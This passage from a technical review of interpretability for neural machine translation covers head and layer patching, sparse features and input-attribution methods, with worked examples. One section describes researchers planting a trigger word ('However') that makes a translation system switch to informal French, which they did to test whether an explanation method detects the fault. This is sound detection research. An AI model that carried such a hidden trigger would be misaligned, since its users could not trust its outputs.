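Lasnier and colleagues studied the translation of whole sentences in 20 directions, all into or out of English. They divided translation into two tasks, writing in the right language and writing something equivalent to the source, and designed a corrupted prompt for each. To find the heads for language, they gave the model five example translations in a mixture of wrong languages. To find the heads for meaning, they gave it examples in the right language that were unrelated to their source sentences.

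When the output is a sentence, researchers must also choose which target token to measure. Lasnier and colleagues chose the position where the clean and corrupted prompts led to the most different next-token probabilities, although using the first token identified many of the same heads.

In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads, fewer than 1%, stood out for each job. The researchers compared the top 5% of heads on the two lists and found a Jaccard index of 0.13. This index is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 50 heads would share 11 or 12. The lists are mostly different, but they overlap about five times as much as random lists of that size would.

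To test whether these heads were sufficient, the researchers removed the instruction and the examples from the prompt, leaving little more than the source sentence. They then added the heads' average outputs from earlier translation prompts to the residual stream at every step, a technique called steering. Steering about 1% of heads from each list gave translations roughly as good as those from an explicit instruction. Steering heads from only one list worked much worse.

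The effect of removing the heads depended on the translation direction. When the model translated out of English, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in a sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English after losing the language heads, but it translated badly after losing the meaning heads. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this difference to English-heavy training, which makes English the default output language.

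"Meaning heads" is a slightly misleading name. The steering experiment used vectors averaged over many prompts, which can't convey the meaning of any one sentence. The results therefore suggest that these heads signal that the output should match the source, while other parts of the model supply the content. Consistent with this, vectors from one language pair usually worked for others. The exceptions involved Wolof, a language the model handles poorly.

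### Components that translation borrows

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that LLMs translate largely with machinery they also use for tasks in a single language. On this view, the model turns the source sentence into abstract features and writes the target sentence from them, with little machinery specific to particular language pairs.

Part of their evidence comes from performance alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on a multilingual knowledge test in the source and target languages accounted for 73.9% of the variation in BLEU between language pairs. Adding a term for the interaction between the two languages raised this to only 74.1%. They also fine-tuned the model mostly on Xhosa text without translations, which raised its Xhosa–English BLEU from 16.8 to 24.8. Fine-tuning on parallel text raised it to 24.9.

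To connect this with particular heads, they compared the probability of a correct translation after the right source sentence and after a different one. Exact patching would have been expensive. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and with 100 examples in each of 56 directions, it would have required more than 5.7 million patched runs. They used attribution patching instead, which estimates a head's effect from a gradient:

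effect of z ≈ ∇_z M · (z_orig − z_cf)

M is the difference in log-probability between the two conditions, z_orig is the head's activation with the right source, and z_cf is its activation with the wrong one. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads.

Several heads were among the 20 most influential in all 56 translation directions. Replacing the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with averages lowered BLEU about twice as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. It also made the model worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on the knowledge test, more so than random replacement did.

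These results don't necessarily contradict the idea of specialised heads, because the two studies make different comparisons. Lasnier and colleagues compare two jobs within translation and find mostly different heads for each, while Brinton and colleagues compare translation with other tasks and find heads that contribute to both. A head that carries content forward from the source could help answer a question about a text without helping to choose the target language.

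A conflict would arise only if someone claimed that the heads for language or meaning serve translation alone. Removing them while the model works in a single language would test that claim. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues can't settle it, because training only the important heads and training random parts of the model both preserved its general knowledge score. Full fine-tuning lowered that score from 45.9 to 42.6.

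The overlap is also better evidence that models reuse heads across tasks than that they have a shared space of meanings. Translation and multiple-choice questions both require a model to use information from earlier in the prompt, so a head that retrieves it would help with both. Removing the translation heads had a smaller effect on a test of grammatical judgement. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that these heads are not completely independent of the task, and that LLMs probably also use other translation mechanisms.

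### English first, then the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched whole layers rather than heads. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failed run.

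A copied vector that improves the translation might supply the sentence's content, or only a general signal about how to translate or which language to use. To tell which, the researchers also tried a vector from a different sentence and the average vector from many sentences. In another test, they added the average difference between successful and failing runs to the original vector.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching a vector from a successful translation run into a failing one had little effect before layer 15. When the successful run was into English and the failing run was into another language, patching at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English. At layer 16, it raised overlap with the English reference by 28.5 points on chrF++, which mainly compares short character sequences. A vector from an unrelated sentence produced the same gain, so the effect did not depend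 on the sentence's content.

The vector's content began to matter at layer 17. When both runs had the same target language, the vector from the matching sentence improved the score by 1.8 points, while one from another sentence lowered it by 2.4. The result was clearer on a reading test, where patching in the vector from a successful run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a vector from an unrelated question left accuracy near chance.

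Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages overlapped more in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers and the choice of sentence already made a small difference at layer 13.

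The figures for the final language are less certain than the others because they come from two pairs of closely related targets. In Gemma, patching switched at most 12% of outputs between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Layer 24 is therefore where the few successful switches began, which may not be where the model normally selects the language.

These stages seem compatible with the results for individual heads. An English default would explain why Gemma 3 12B kept writing English without its language heads. The reading test also fits the idea that translation reuses mechanisms from other tasks, since content became available at the same layer in reading and translation.

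### Features without control

Qian and Scherrer next tested whether a small set of interpretable features carries the language signals. For each layer, they took the direction that separates successful runs from failing ones and measured how much of it the top 50 features of a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct.

The features captured about 80% of the English signal at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the signal had the most effect. Copying or adding the complete signal made 76% to 97% of outputs English. Adding the selected English features, removing those for the other language, or doing both left the share of English outputs at its usual 0% to 5%.

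For closely related languages, by contrast, the features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing them didn't switch the language. A sparse feature can thus represent a language clearly without controlling it, at least at the position where the researchers intervened.

That last condition is important because copying the entire vector hardly worked for these languages either, switching only 6% or 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without any patch. The features may have failed because the relevant information was at other tokens, such as the name of the target language earlier in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer likewise warn against treating a failed patch at a single position and layer as evidence that a signal is absent.

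Harrasse and colleagues had more success swapping late-layer language features in their smaller models. The correct word in the new language moved much higher in the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually required further changes to features or a search for the right swap strength. Their features came from cross-layer transcoders, and their models weren't translating, so the two results don't directly conflict.

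### From a patch to an explanation

What a patch can detect depends heavily on how the two runs differ:

| Study | Difference between the runs | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of the translation request becomes meaningless | Response to the request |
| Lasnier and colleagues, language | Examples are in the wrong languages | Choice of target language |
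| Lasnier and colleagues, meaning | Examples don't match their sources | The requirement to preserve meaning |
| Brinton and colleagues | The source sentence changes | Use of the source's content |
| Qian and Scherrer | The translation direction changes | Language and usable content |

Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to the model that Zhang and colleagues had used. Four of the earlier study's top five heads turned out to be language heads, which makes sense because that study's altered prompts had often removed the name of the target language. But the head that Zhang and colleagues ranked first had an effect close to zero. The method also did not recover the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in another model. Those heads link particular words, and both of Lasnier and colleagues' corrupted prompts keep the same source sentence.

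Averaging over sentences can hide the effect of a head that matters only for some inputs. If a head raises the log-probability of the right word by 1 in half the sentences and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its mean effect is zero.

Attribution patching adds an error of its own because it assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation. Suppose that M = 4z − z², where z is a head's activation, and that z is 2 with the right source and 0 with the wrong one. The exact effect is 4, but the curve is flat at z = 2, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. Brinton and colleagues checked that the high-scoring heads mattered by removing them and measuring BLEU. This check doesn't reveal heads that the approximation wrongly scored near zero.

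Even an exact patch can miss important parts of a model when they are redundant. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may leave the translation unchanged, while removing both ruins it. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats successful pruning as a sign of redundancy and cites work in which a head's effect depends on its context. Patching groups of heads can reveal such dependencies, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable.

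A result about one model may also not hold for another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the same numbered head to do the same job in another model. He compared language models that differed only in their random starting point and looked for heads that attend to the previous word. They emerged at similar times in training, but their positions varied more. This favours claims about what a component does, or about the order of stages, over claims about exact locations. Zhang and colleagues found that more pre-training also changed the set of important heads considerably, while fine-tuning on translations hardly changed it.

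### What an intervention explains about "lieu"

These studies connect the two lines of research by explaining internal parts through their effects on behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues can call a head a language head because the output changes language without it. They draw model-level conclusions by averaging changes in particular outputs.

If an LLM writes "Elle a toujours eu lieu", patching its language heads could show why the last word is French, but not why it is "lieu" rather than "endroit". The earlier patch from "taken time" would be more useful for explaining that choice.

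Even when patching a head has a large effect, the result doesn't show how much each English word contributed. The head may have received its information from "place", from "taken", or from a later token where the model had already combined them.

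## Tracing an output word to the source words

Input attribution estimates how much each English word contributed to one French word, whereas patching measures the effect of an internal component. Repeating the attribution for every French word gives a matrix with a row for each English word and a column for each French word.

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. The least demanding use only finished translations, while others use output probabilities, gradients or the values inside each layer. The methods also rest on different assumptions about what it means for a word to be absent, so two methods can give different results for the same word in the same model.

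### Learning from changed sentences

In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) studied the translation system only through its inputs and outputs. They translated many variations of a sentence and looked for source words whose presence was associated with particular output words.

They created the variations with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a partly random vector and then back into a sentence. Repeating this for "Students said they looked forward to his class" gave sentences such as "Students said they looked forward to his history". They used 50 or 100 variations for each explanation.

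For each word yⱼ in the original translation, they then fitted a logistic regression:

P(yⱼ ∈ ỹ | x̃) = σ(θⱼ · φ(x̃))

Here x̃ is a varied sentence and ỹ is its translation. φ(x̃) is a list of ones and zeros that records which original source words are still present, θⱼ holds one coefficient per source word, and σ converts the sum of the coefficients for the words present into a probability. Suppose the coefficients for "lieu" were 3 for "place", 2 for "taken", −1 each for "It" and "has", and 0 for the rest. The predicted probability of "lieu" would be 0.95 with every word present, 0.73 without "taken" and 0.50 without "place".

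The coefficients form a graph that connects every source word with every output word. The last step divides this graph into groups by cutting the weakest links it can, allowing for the uncertainty in each coefficient. In the running example, it might put "taken", "place", "eu" and "lieu" in one group, which suits an idiom better than a separate score for each pair of words.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the method could find a known fault by planting one. They took about 6,000 English–French pairs with informal French, added "However" to the start of the English, and trained a system on these and a million pairs without the word. The system translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu", and the method linked "However" to "tu" and "peux". Without "However", the system switched to formal French. They also applied the method to Microsoft's Azure translator,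 which had no planted fault. There it linked "doctor" to the masculine "ce" and "charming" to the feminine "danseuse" (dancer).

The system translates each variation from the beginning, so the target prefix can change. If a variation changes "Elle" to "Il" in the translation, later French words may change for that reason alone. The coefficients include these effects, which pass through the prefix and the search procedure. The other methods below hold the prefix fixed, so their scores exclude them.

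The variations can also be too strange to be informative. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola increased the randomness, the sentence about students became "What having they: visit to his language?" A system's translation of that is little evidence of how it handles the original. But with too little randomness, most source words appear in every variation, so their coefficients can't be estimated.

### Removing one word at a time

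With access to the model's embeddings and probabilities, a researcher can remove a word without inventing a new sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, define the prediction difference of a word w as:

φ(w) = P(y | c) − P(y | c \ w)

Here y is the output token and c is its context (the source sentence and the target prefix). In c \ w, a vector of zeros replaces the embedding of w. If this lowers the probability of "lieu" from 0.95 to 0.35, w scores 0.60.

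Prediction difference takes little compute for short sentences. The running example has six source tokens, counting the full stop, so the method needs one normal run and six altered ones. Because the French prefix stays fixed, each run gives the probabilities of all six French tokens.

The method assumes that removing one word at a time shows how much each word contributes. As the earlier example of "taken" and "place" showed, two words that only work together can both receive nearly all the credit. If two words supply the same information, both can receive none, because either one makes up for the loss of the other. The zero vector also has the validity problem described earlier, since the model never saw one in training.

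### Estimating the effect from a gradient

A gradient measures how fast the probability of an output token changes as each number in a word's embedding changes. If g is the gradient of P(y | c) with respect to the embedding w, Li and colleagues give two ways to turn it into a score:

gradient norm: φ(w) = ‖g‖₁

gradient times input: φ(w) = g · w

The gradient norm adds up the absolute values in g and so measures sensitivity. Using it to judge importance assumes that a word matters if small changes to its embedding affect the output. Gradient times input also takes account of the embedding's values. Suppose "place" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient for "lieu" is (0.3, 0.1). The norm is 0.4, and gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the gradient were (−0.3, −0.1), the norm would still be 0.4, but gradient times input would be −0.5.

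Gradient times input approximates prediction difference, using the slope at the original sentence to estimate the effect of removing a word. If the probability changed linearly as the word's embedding shrank to zero, the total change would be exactly g · w. Ferrando notes that gradient methods assume a highly nonlinear network is approximately linear near its input.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, derived the same score in a different way. They treated each source word as a switch set to 1 and calculated how much the output probability would change if the switch moved slightly. They also pointed out that this score has an advantage over attention, because it can give different explanations for different output words. The gradient is computed for a particular output word, while the decoder computes its attention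 weights before it chooses a word, so those weights are the same whether it writes "lieu" or "endroit".

The linear assumption fails badly when a prediction is saturated, meaning that small changes no longer affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a model is almost certain of "toujours", slightly weakening "always" may hardly change the probability.

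### Smoothing the gradient

Ding, Xu and Koehn tried to reduce this problem with SmoothGrad, a technique from computer vision. They added random noise to the word embeddings, calculated the gradient scores, repeated this 30 times and averaged the results. Some of the noisy inputs should fall where the function isn't flat, and erratic local slopes should partly cancel out.

They then aligned each target word with its highest-scoring source words and compared the result with human alignments. The table gives alignment error rates (AER) in percent for German–English, with the model made to produce the reference translation. "Gradient size" is the average absolute value of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as the gradient norm.

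| Architecture | Attention | Gradient size | Gradient size, smoothed | Gradient times input | Gradient times input, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 39.0 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 51.1 | 36.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

Without smoothing, gradient times input was far worse than attention for the Transformer. Smoothing cut its error rate by more than half, but it was still higher than the 28.4% of fast_align, a statistical aligner. Averaging attention weights over the same noise did not help, so the improvement didn't come from averaging alone.

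Ding, Xu and Koehn concluded that the Transformer is so nonlinear that the slope at a single point is nearly always a poor guide to its wider behaviour. The noise used for smoothing has to be large enough to reach beyond that point, but when they doubled it, the Transformer's alignments became almost random. They also tuned the noise on 30 sentences from the German–English test set, so the Transformer's smoothed results are slightly optimistic.

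A smoothed score describes the model's average behaviour around a sentence, which may differ from its behaviour on the sentence itself. As with attention, a lower alignment error rate does not show that the scores are more faithful. Ding, Xu and Koehn themselves advised against using alignment to evaluate such methods, because alignment is ambiguous.

### Following a path from an empty input

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation differently. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. For the m-th source word, the score is:

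IG(xₘ) = (xₘ − x′ₘ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xₘ dα

F is the probability of the output token, and α goes from 0 at the empty input to 1 at the real one. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1.

This is an instance of a general property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real input x and on the empty input x′. Single gradients don't have this property.

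He and colleagues used a sequence of all-zero embeddings as the empty input and approximated the integral with 300 steps. This is their full matrix for the running example, with totals added:

| English | Elle | a | toujours | eu | lieu | . | Sum | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| has | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
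| always | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| taken | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| place | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| . | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.38 | | |

Most of the credit for "toujours" goes to "always", which contributes 0.72 of the 0.87. The credit for "eu" and "lieu" is more mixed, as expected for an idiom, and "place" contributes 0.42 to "eu" and 0.45 to "lieu".

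By completeness, the total for "lieu" means that the English sentence raised the word's probability by about 0.88, compared with an all-zero source and the same French prefix. The lower totals are harder to interpret because the matrix alone doesn't show why they are low. The 0.21 for "Elle" may be low because the model split its probability between "Elle" and "Il". The 0.38 for the full stop may be low because a full stop is likely after "Elle a toujours eu lieu", whatever the English sentence is.

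A negative score means that, along the path, the source word lowered the probability of the output word. "It" has a score of −0.20 for "a", perhaps because the word made another French verb more likely. The probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary sum to 1, so evidence for one token is usually evidence against others. A negative score doesn't mean that the source word had no effect or that the translation is wrong.

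To measure a word's importance for the whole translation, He and colleagues added up its row and put the sums through a softmax. The importance of "always" is e^0.91 divided by the sum of the corresponding values for all six words, or 2.48 / 11.13 = 0.22. (The rounded sums give "It" 0.11 rather than their 0.12.) Softmax shrinks the relative differences between words. The sum for "always" is four times the sum for "It", but its importance is only about twice as high, and a word with a sum of zero would still receive some importance.

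Adding up the row also lets opposite effects cancel. "It" comes last partly because its 0.27 for "Elle" and −0.20 for "a" nearly offset each other. If we added absolute values instead, "It" would total 0.77 and rank third, behind "place" and "always". Its low importance score therefore doesn't mean that "It" had little effect on the individual French words.

### What counts as an empty input

Integrated gradients avoid saturation but depend on the choice of empty input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and zero embeddings for text, and recommend checking that the model's output on the empty input is near zero. A near-zero output may be impossible in translation, because the French prefix remains and can make some tokens likely by itself. A different empty input, such as a row of full stops, would generally give different scores, though each set would still sum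 to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the empty input used.

Halfway along the path between the two inputs, each embedding has half its normal values and might not match that of any word in the vocabulary. Integrated gradients therefore avoid turning the sentence into a different one, but they still run the model on inputs it was not trained to handle.

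Even with a fixed starting point, there can be several reasonable ways to share the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the two values could change, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these answers somewhat subjective.

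An idiom may behave much like this function if the model needs evidence from both "taken" and "place" to write "lieu". The 0.11 for "taken" could then be low because "place" was the limiting word along the path, even if the model would never have written "lieu" without "taken".

### Which words matter in which language pair

He and colleagues also averaged their importance scores over test sets to see which kinds of source words a Transformer depends on. For each part of speech, they compared its share of the total importance with its share of the words. For example, nouns made up 38.3% of the Chinese words but received 40.7% of the importance, a relative increase of 6.3%.

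| Source words | Chinese–English | English–French | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6.3% | +4.1% | −8.0% |
| Verbs | −3.0% | −10.3% | −3.2% |
| Adjectives | −9.4% | −5.3% | −6.4% |
| Prepositions | −8.9% | +10.0% | +17.1% |
| Determiners | 0.0% | −1.0% | −8.0% |
| Punctuation | −4.4% | −9.0% | +25.5% |

The result for English–Japanese punctuation surprised He and colleagues, since punctuation adds little to the meaning of most sentences. They suggest that punctuation helps the model divide a sentence into units, which it then has to reorder for Japanese. This is plausible but untested. Most of the other differences are modest, although the softmax may make them look smaller than they are by pulling all the words in a sentence towards equal importance.

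Words that correspond to two or more target words were more important in all three pairs, by 68%, 10% and 22%. Words with no counterpart in the translation were less important, by 15%, 8% and 7%. These results follow partly from how He and colleagues calculated importance. A Chinese word that becomes three English words can be credited in three columns of the matrix, so its sum would tend to be higher even if the model didn't depend on it more for any single English word. By contrast, a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree had almost no relation to its importance.

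### Dividing the credit layer by layer

Relevance propagation uses the values of the network's individual neurons. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to recurrent translation models with attention. If a neuron v adds up its inputs u with weights W, the share of v that comes from one input is:

w(u→v) = W(u,v) · u / Σᵤ′ W(u′,v) · u′

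The method uses these shares to pass the value being explained back through each layer to the words. Suppose the inputs are u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, and the intermediate neurons are z₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ = 4 and z₂ = 3u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 4. The output is v = z₁ + 0.5z₂ = 6, so z₁ receives 4 and z₂ receives 2. Each input supplied half of z₁, while u₁ supplied three quarters of z₂. The final scores are 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 3.5 for u₁ and 2.5 for u₂, which add up to 6.

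The method assumes that a neuron's value can be divided in proportion to its weighted inputs, and it ignores the nonlinear function that usually follows. The shares can become extreme when inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares are 10 and −9. Where the network multiplies two values, as it does with attention weights, Ding, Liu and colleagues divide the credit in proportion to the two values. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 would receive 90% of the credit, though neither could have produced the result without the other. Ding, Xu and Koehn questioned whether the method is mathematically sound for attention models.

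Another objection, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that relevance propagation can assign different scores to the same word in two networks that give identical outputs for every input but have different internal structures. Integrated gradients give the same scores for both networks, because these scores depend only on the function a network computes. Whether this is an advantage depends on what one wants to explain, since integrated gradients also can't distinguish the two models of "take place" described earlier if both compute exactly the same function.

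In Chinese–English examples, relevance propagation found influences that attention didn't show. When the system wrote "visit" after "my", attention pointed to the Chinese word for "visit", while relevance propagation also gave weight to the Chinese for "is" and to the English "my". In another example, the system left out a negation and wrote "we will talk about development", even though the Chinese word for "not" had the highest relevance when it wrote "about". Ding, Liu and colleagues suggest that the English prefix "will talk" had the main influence on the output. A high relevance score for a source word therefore doesn't guarantee that its meaning reaches the translation.

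### Silencing a word inside a layer

Value zeroing is designed for Transformers. Removing a word from a layer's input changes the queries and keys, and so changes how much attention the other words receive. To avoid this, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set only a word's value vector to zero, in every head of the layer. The attention weights stay the same, but the word no longer adds anything. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's output vector at position i before and after this change:

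C(i, j) = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ without j, x̃ᵢ)

If silencing a word changes a vector from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the two is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The calculation includes the feed-forward network and the residual connection, which attention weights leave out. It assumes that the change in a vector's direction measures how much the silenced word contributed, so the score would be zero if the vector only became shorter.

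Mohebbi and colleagues developed value zeroing for encoder-only models such as BERT. They tested it on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, as "Kristen" determines "has" in "Kristen has fixed this chair". Value zeroing gave the determining word much more weight than raw attention did.

However, a value-zeroing score isn't tied to a particular output word and can't be negative. It may show that zeroing the value vector of "place" changed the decoder's vector, but not whether the change favoured "lieu" or "endroit". Above the first layer, it also has the same weakness as attention, because the vector at "place" may already contain information from "taken".

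### From many numbers to one score per word

Gradient methods first produce a number for every dimension of a source word's embedding, and researchers have to reduce these several hundred numbers to one score for the word. He and colleagues' completeness property holds only if the numbers are added up, but researchers often take the vector's length (its L2 norm) instead, which makes every score positive. Suppose a word's embedding has two dimensions, which contribute 0.6 and −0.6. The sum is 0 because the contributions cancel out, but the length is 0.85 because both are large.

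*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* tested how much attribution maps help a second model to translate, and reports that lengths always worked better than averages. This is evidence that lengths are useful, but they don't show whether a word made the output more or less likely.

The same study then rescaled each column so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. In He and colleagues' matrix, this would change the 0.45 for "place" under "lieu" to 1, and the −0.05 for the full stop to 0. It would also change the 0.27 for "It" under "Elle" to 1, hiding that the English sentence had much less influence on "Elle" than on "lieu".

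A model may split a word into subword tokens, such as "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", each with its own score. Explaining the whole word also requires combining these scores. If they were 0.3 and −0.1, the word would receive 0.2 by addition, 0.1 by averaging or 0.3 by taking the maximum. Addition preserves completeness but tends to favour words with many pieces. Methods that remove tokens have a further difficulty, because deleting only "anation" leaves the fragment "Expl" in the sentence.

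*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is a Python library that makes these choices explicit. It can apply gradient, attention and perturbation methods to encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and users can choose how to combine scores across dimensions and subwords. It can also attribute a translation supplied by the user instead of the model's own. Version 0.6.0 added value zeroing.

One experiment by Sarti and colleagues shows how much the choice of method can matter. They had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences about occupations that used the gender-neutral pronoun "o". The English translations used "she" only five times and never used a neutral pronoun. For each sentence, they measured how much the occupation word contributed to the English pronoun, then checked whether this score was higher for occupations with a less equal gender balance in US labour statistics.

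The rank correlation was 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.22 for gradient times input, both statistically significant. For integrated gradients it was 0.09, which was not significant. A researcher using only integrated gradients would have found no clear sign that the model gave more weight to stereotyped occupations. All three scores were vector lengths, so the integrated gradients lost their sign and completeness. For occupations of several tokens, the researchers used only the first token's score.

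In another example, a multilingual model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn baan" (his job). For "zijn", gradient times input gave "her" a score of 0.21, "teacher" 0.03, and "leraar" (male teacher), a Dutch word the model had already written, 0.13. If these scores are also vector lengths, which have no sign, "her" may have made "zijn" less likely. A matrix of source words alone would leave out "leraar". Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract* that it is often unclear what should count as an input to a generative language model, because the words it has already written are both outputs and inputs.

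## Why the model chose this word rather than another

To translate "You cannot bring your dog here" into French, a system has to choose between the formal "votre" and the informal "ton" for "your". The English sentence doesn't show which is right, but if the translation so far is "Vous ne pouvez pas amener", the formal "Vous" does. A researcher who divided the credit for "votre" among only the English words would probably give most of it to "your" and miss the influence of "Vous" on the formality.

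An explanation based only on the source words omits part of the cause, the target prefix. It also doesn't explain why the system chose one word over another. The source word "your" explains why the system wrote a possessive, but not why it wrote "votre" instead of "ton".

### Source and prefix as shares of one total

The noise test by Ferrando and Costa-jussà measures the influence of the source and the prefix separately. The two variances don't add up to a fixed total, so they don't show what share of a prediction came from each.

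In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov obtained such shares from relevance propagation, which keeps the total constant. They start from the logit of the most probable token. At each decoder layer, part of the relevance passes through cross-attention to the encoder and eventually reaches the source words. The rest ends up on the prefix. With the total scaled to 1, the shares at step t satisfy:

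Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

The first token has no prefix, so its source share is 1. For "lieu", suppose "place" received 0.35, "taken" 0.15 and the other English tokens 0.10 in total. The source share would be 0.60, and the French prefix would receive the remaining 0.40.

The researchers used a version of the method that counts only positive contributions, so that no share is negative. If a neuron receives 3, 1 and −2 from its inputs, the first two get 75% and 25% of the credit and the third gets none. A word that made "lieu" less likely would therefore seem to have had no effect. They had also tried counting negative contributions, but the resulting maps didn't look reasonable to them, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

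Voita, Sennrich and Titov's main model was a Transformer trained on a million English–French sentence pairs, and they averaged the relevance shares over 1,000 pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew, and dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence marker. They explain that a longer prefix makes it clearer which source words to use and gives the model more text to stay consistent with. Part of the decline may be mechanical, because the number of prefix tokens that can receive relevance keeps growing while the source stays the same length.

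The prefix's content mattered as well as its length. The source share was higher when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a human one, perhaps because the model's translations are simpler. When the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, the source share dropped at every position, even after a single unrelated token.

Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words. Within one training run, however, the source share first fell while the contributions became more concentrated, then rose as the model began to draw on more words, and then changed little. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* suggests that the model learns simple patterns first, such as word-by-word translation, and begins to use broader context later.

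Some experiments changed the training in ways that should shift the balance. Replacing 10% of the target tokens at random makes the prefix less reliable, and models trained this way had a higher source share. Models trained on randomly altered source sentences had a lower source share when given unrelated prefixes. Models trained with minimum risk training, in which a model learns from its own translations instead of always continuing a human prefix, had the highest source share with unrelated prefixes. These results support using the shares to compare models more than they support an exact figure, such as 0.60 for one word. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* also puts more weight on changes in the shares than on their absolute values.

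### Following contributions through the layers

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure each input word's share of the influence on individual predictions, as well as the average share. Their method, ALTI+, calculates how much each vector contributes to the next within a layer, then multiplies these contributions along every path from an input word to the decoder's final vector.

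Within a layer, the output x̃ᵢ of an attention block is (apart from a constant) a sum of transformed input vectors Tᵢ(xⱼ). An input contributes more if its transformed vector lies closer to the output:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖ − ‖x̃ᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖) / (the sum of the same quantity over all inputs)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose the output (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1). The output's length is 6, and the two vectors lie at distances of 2 and 4 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives scores of 4 and 2, so the vectors contribute 67% and 33%. A long vector that points away from the output gets nothing, whereas a comparison of vector lengths would ignore its direction.

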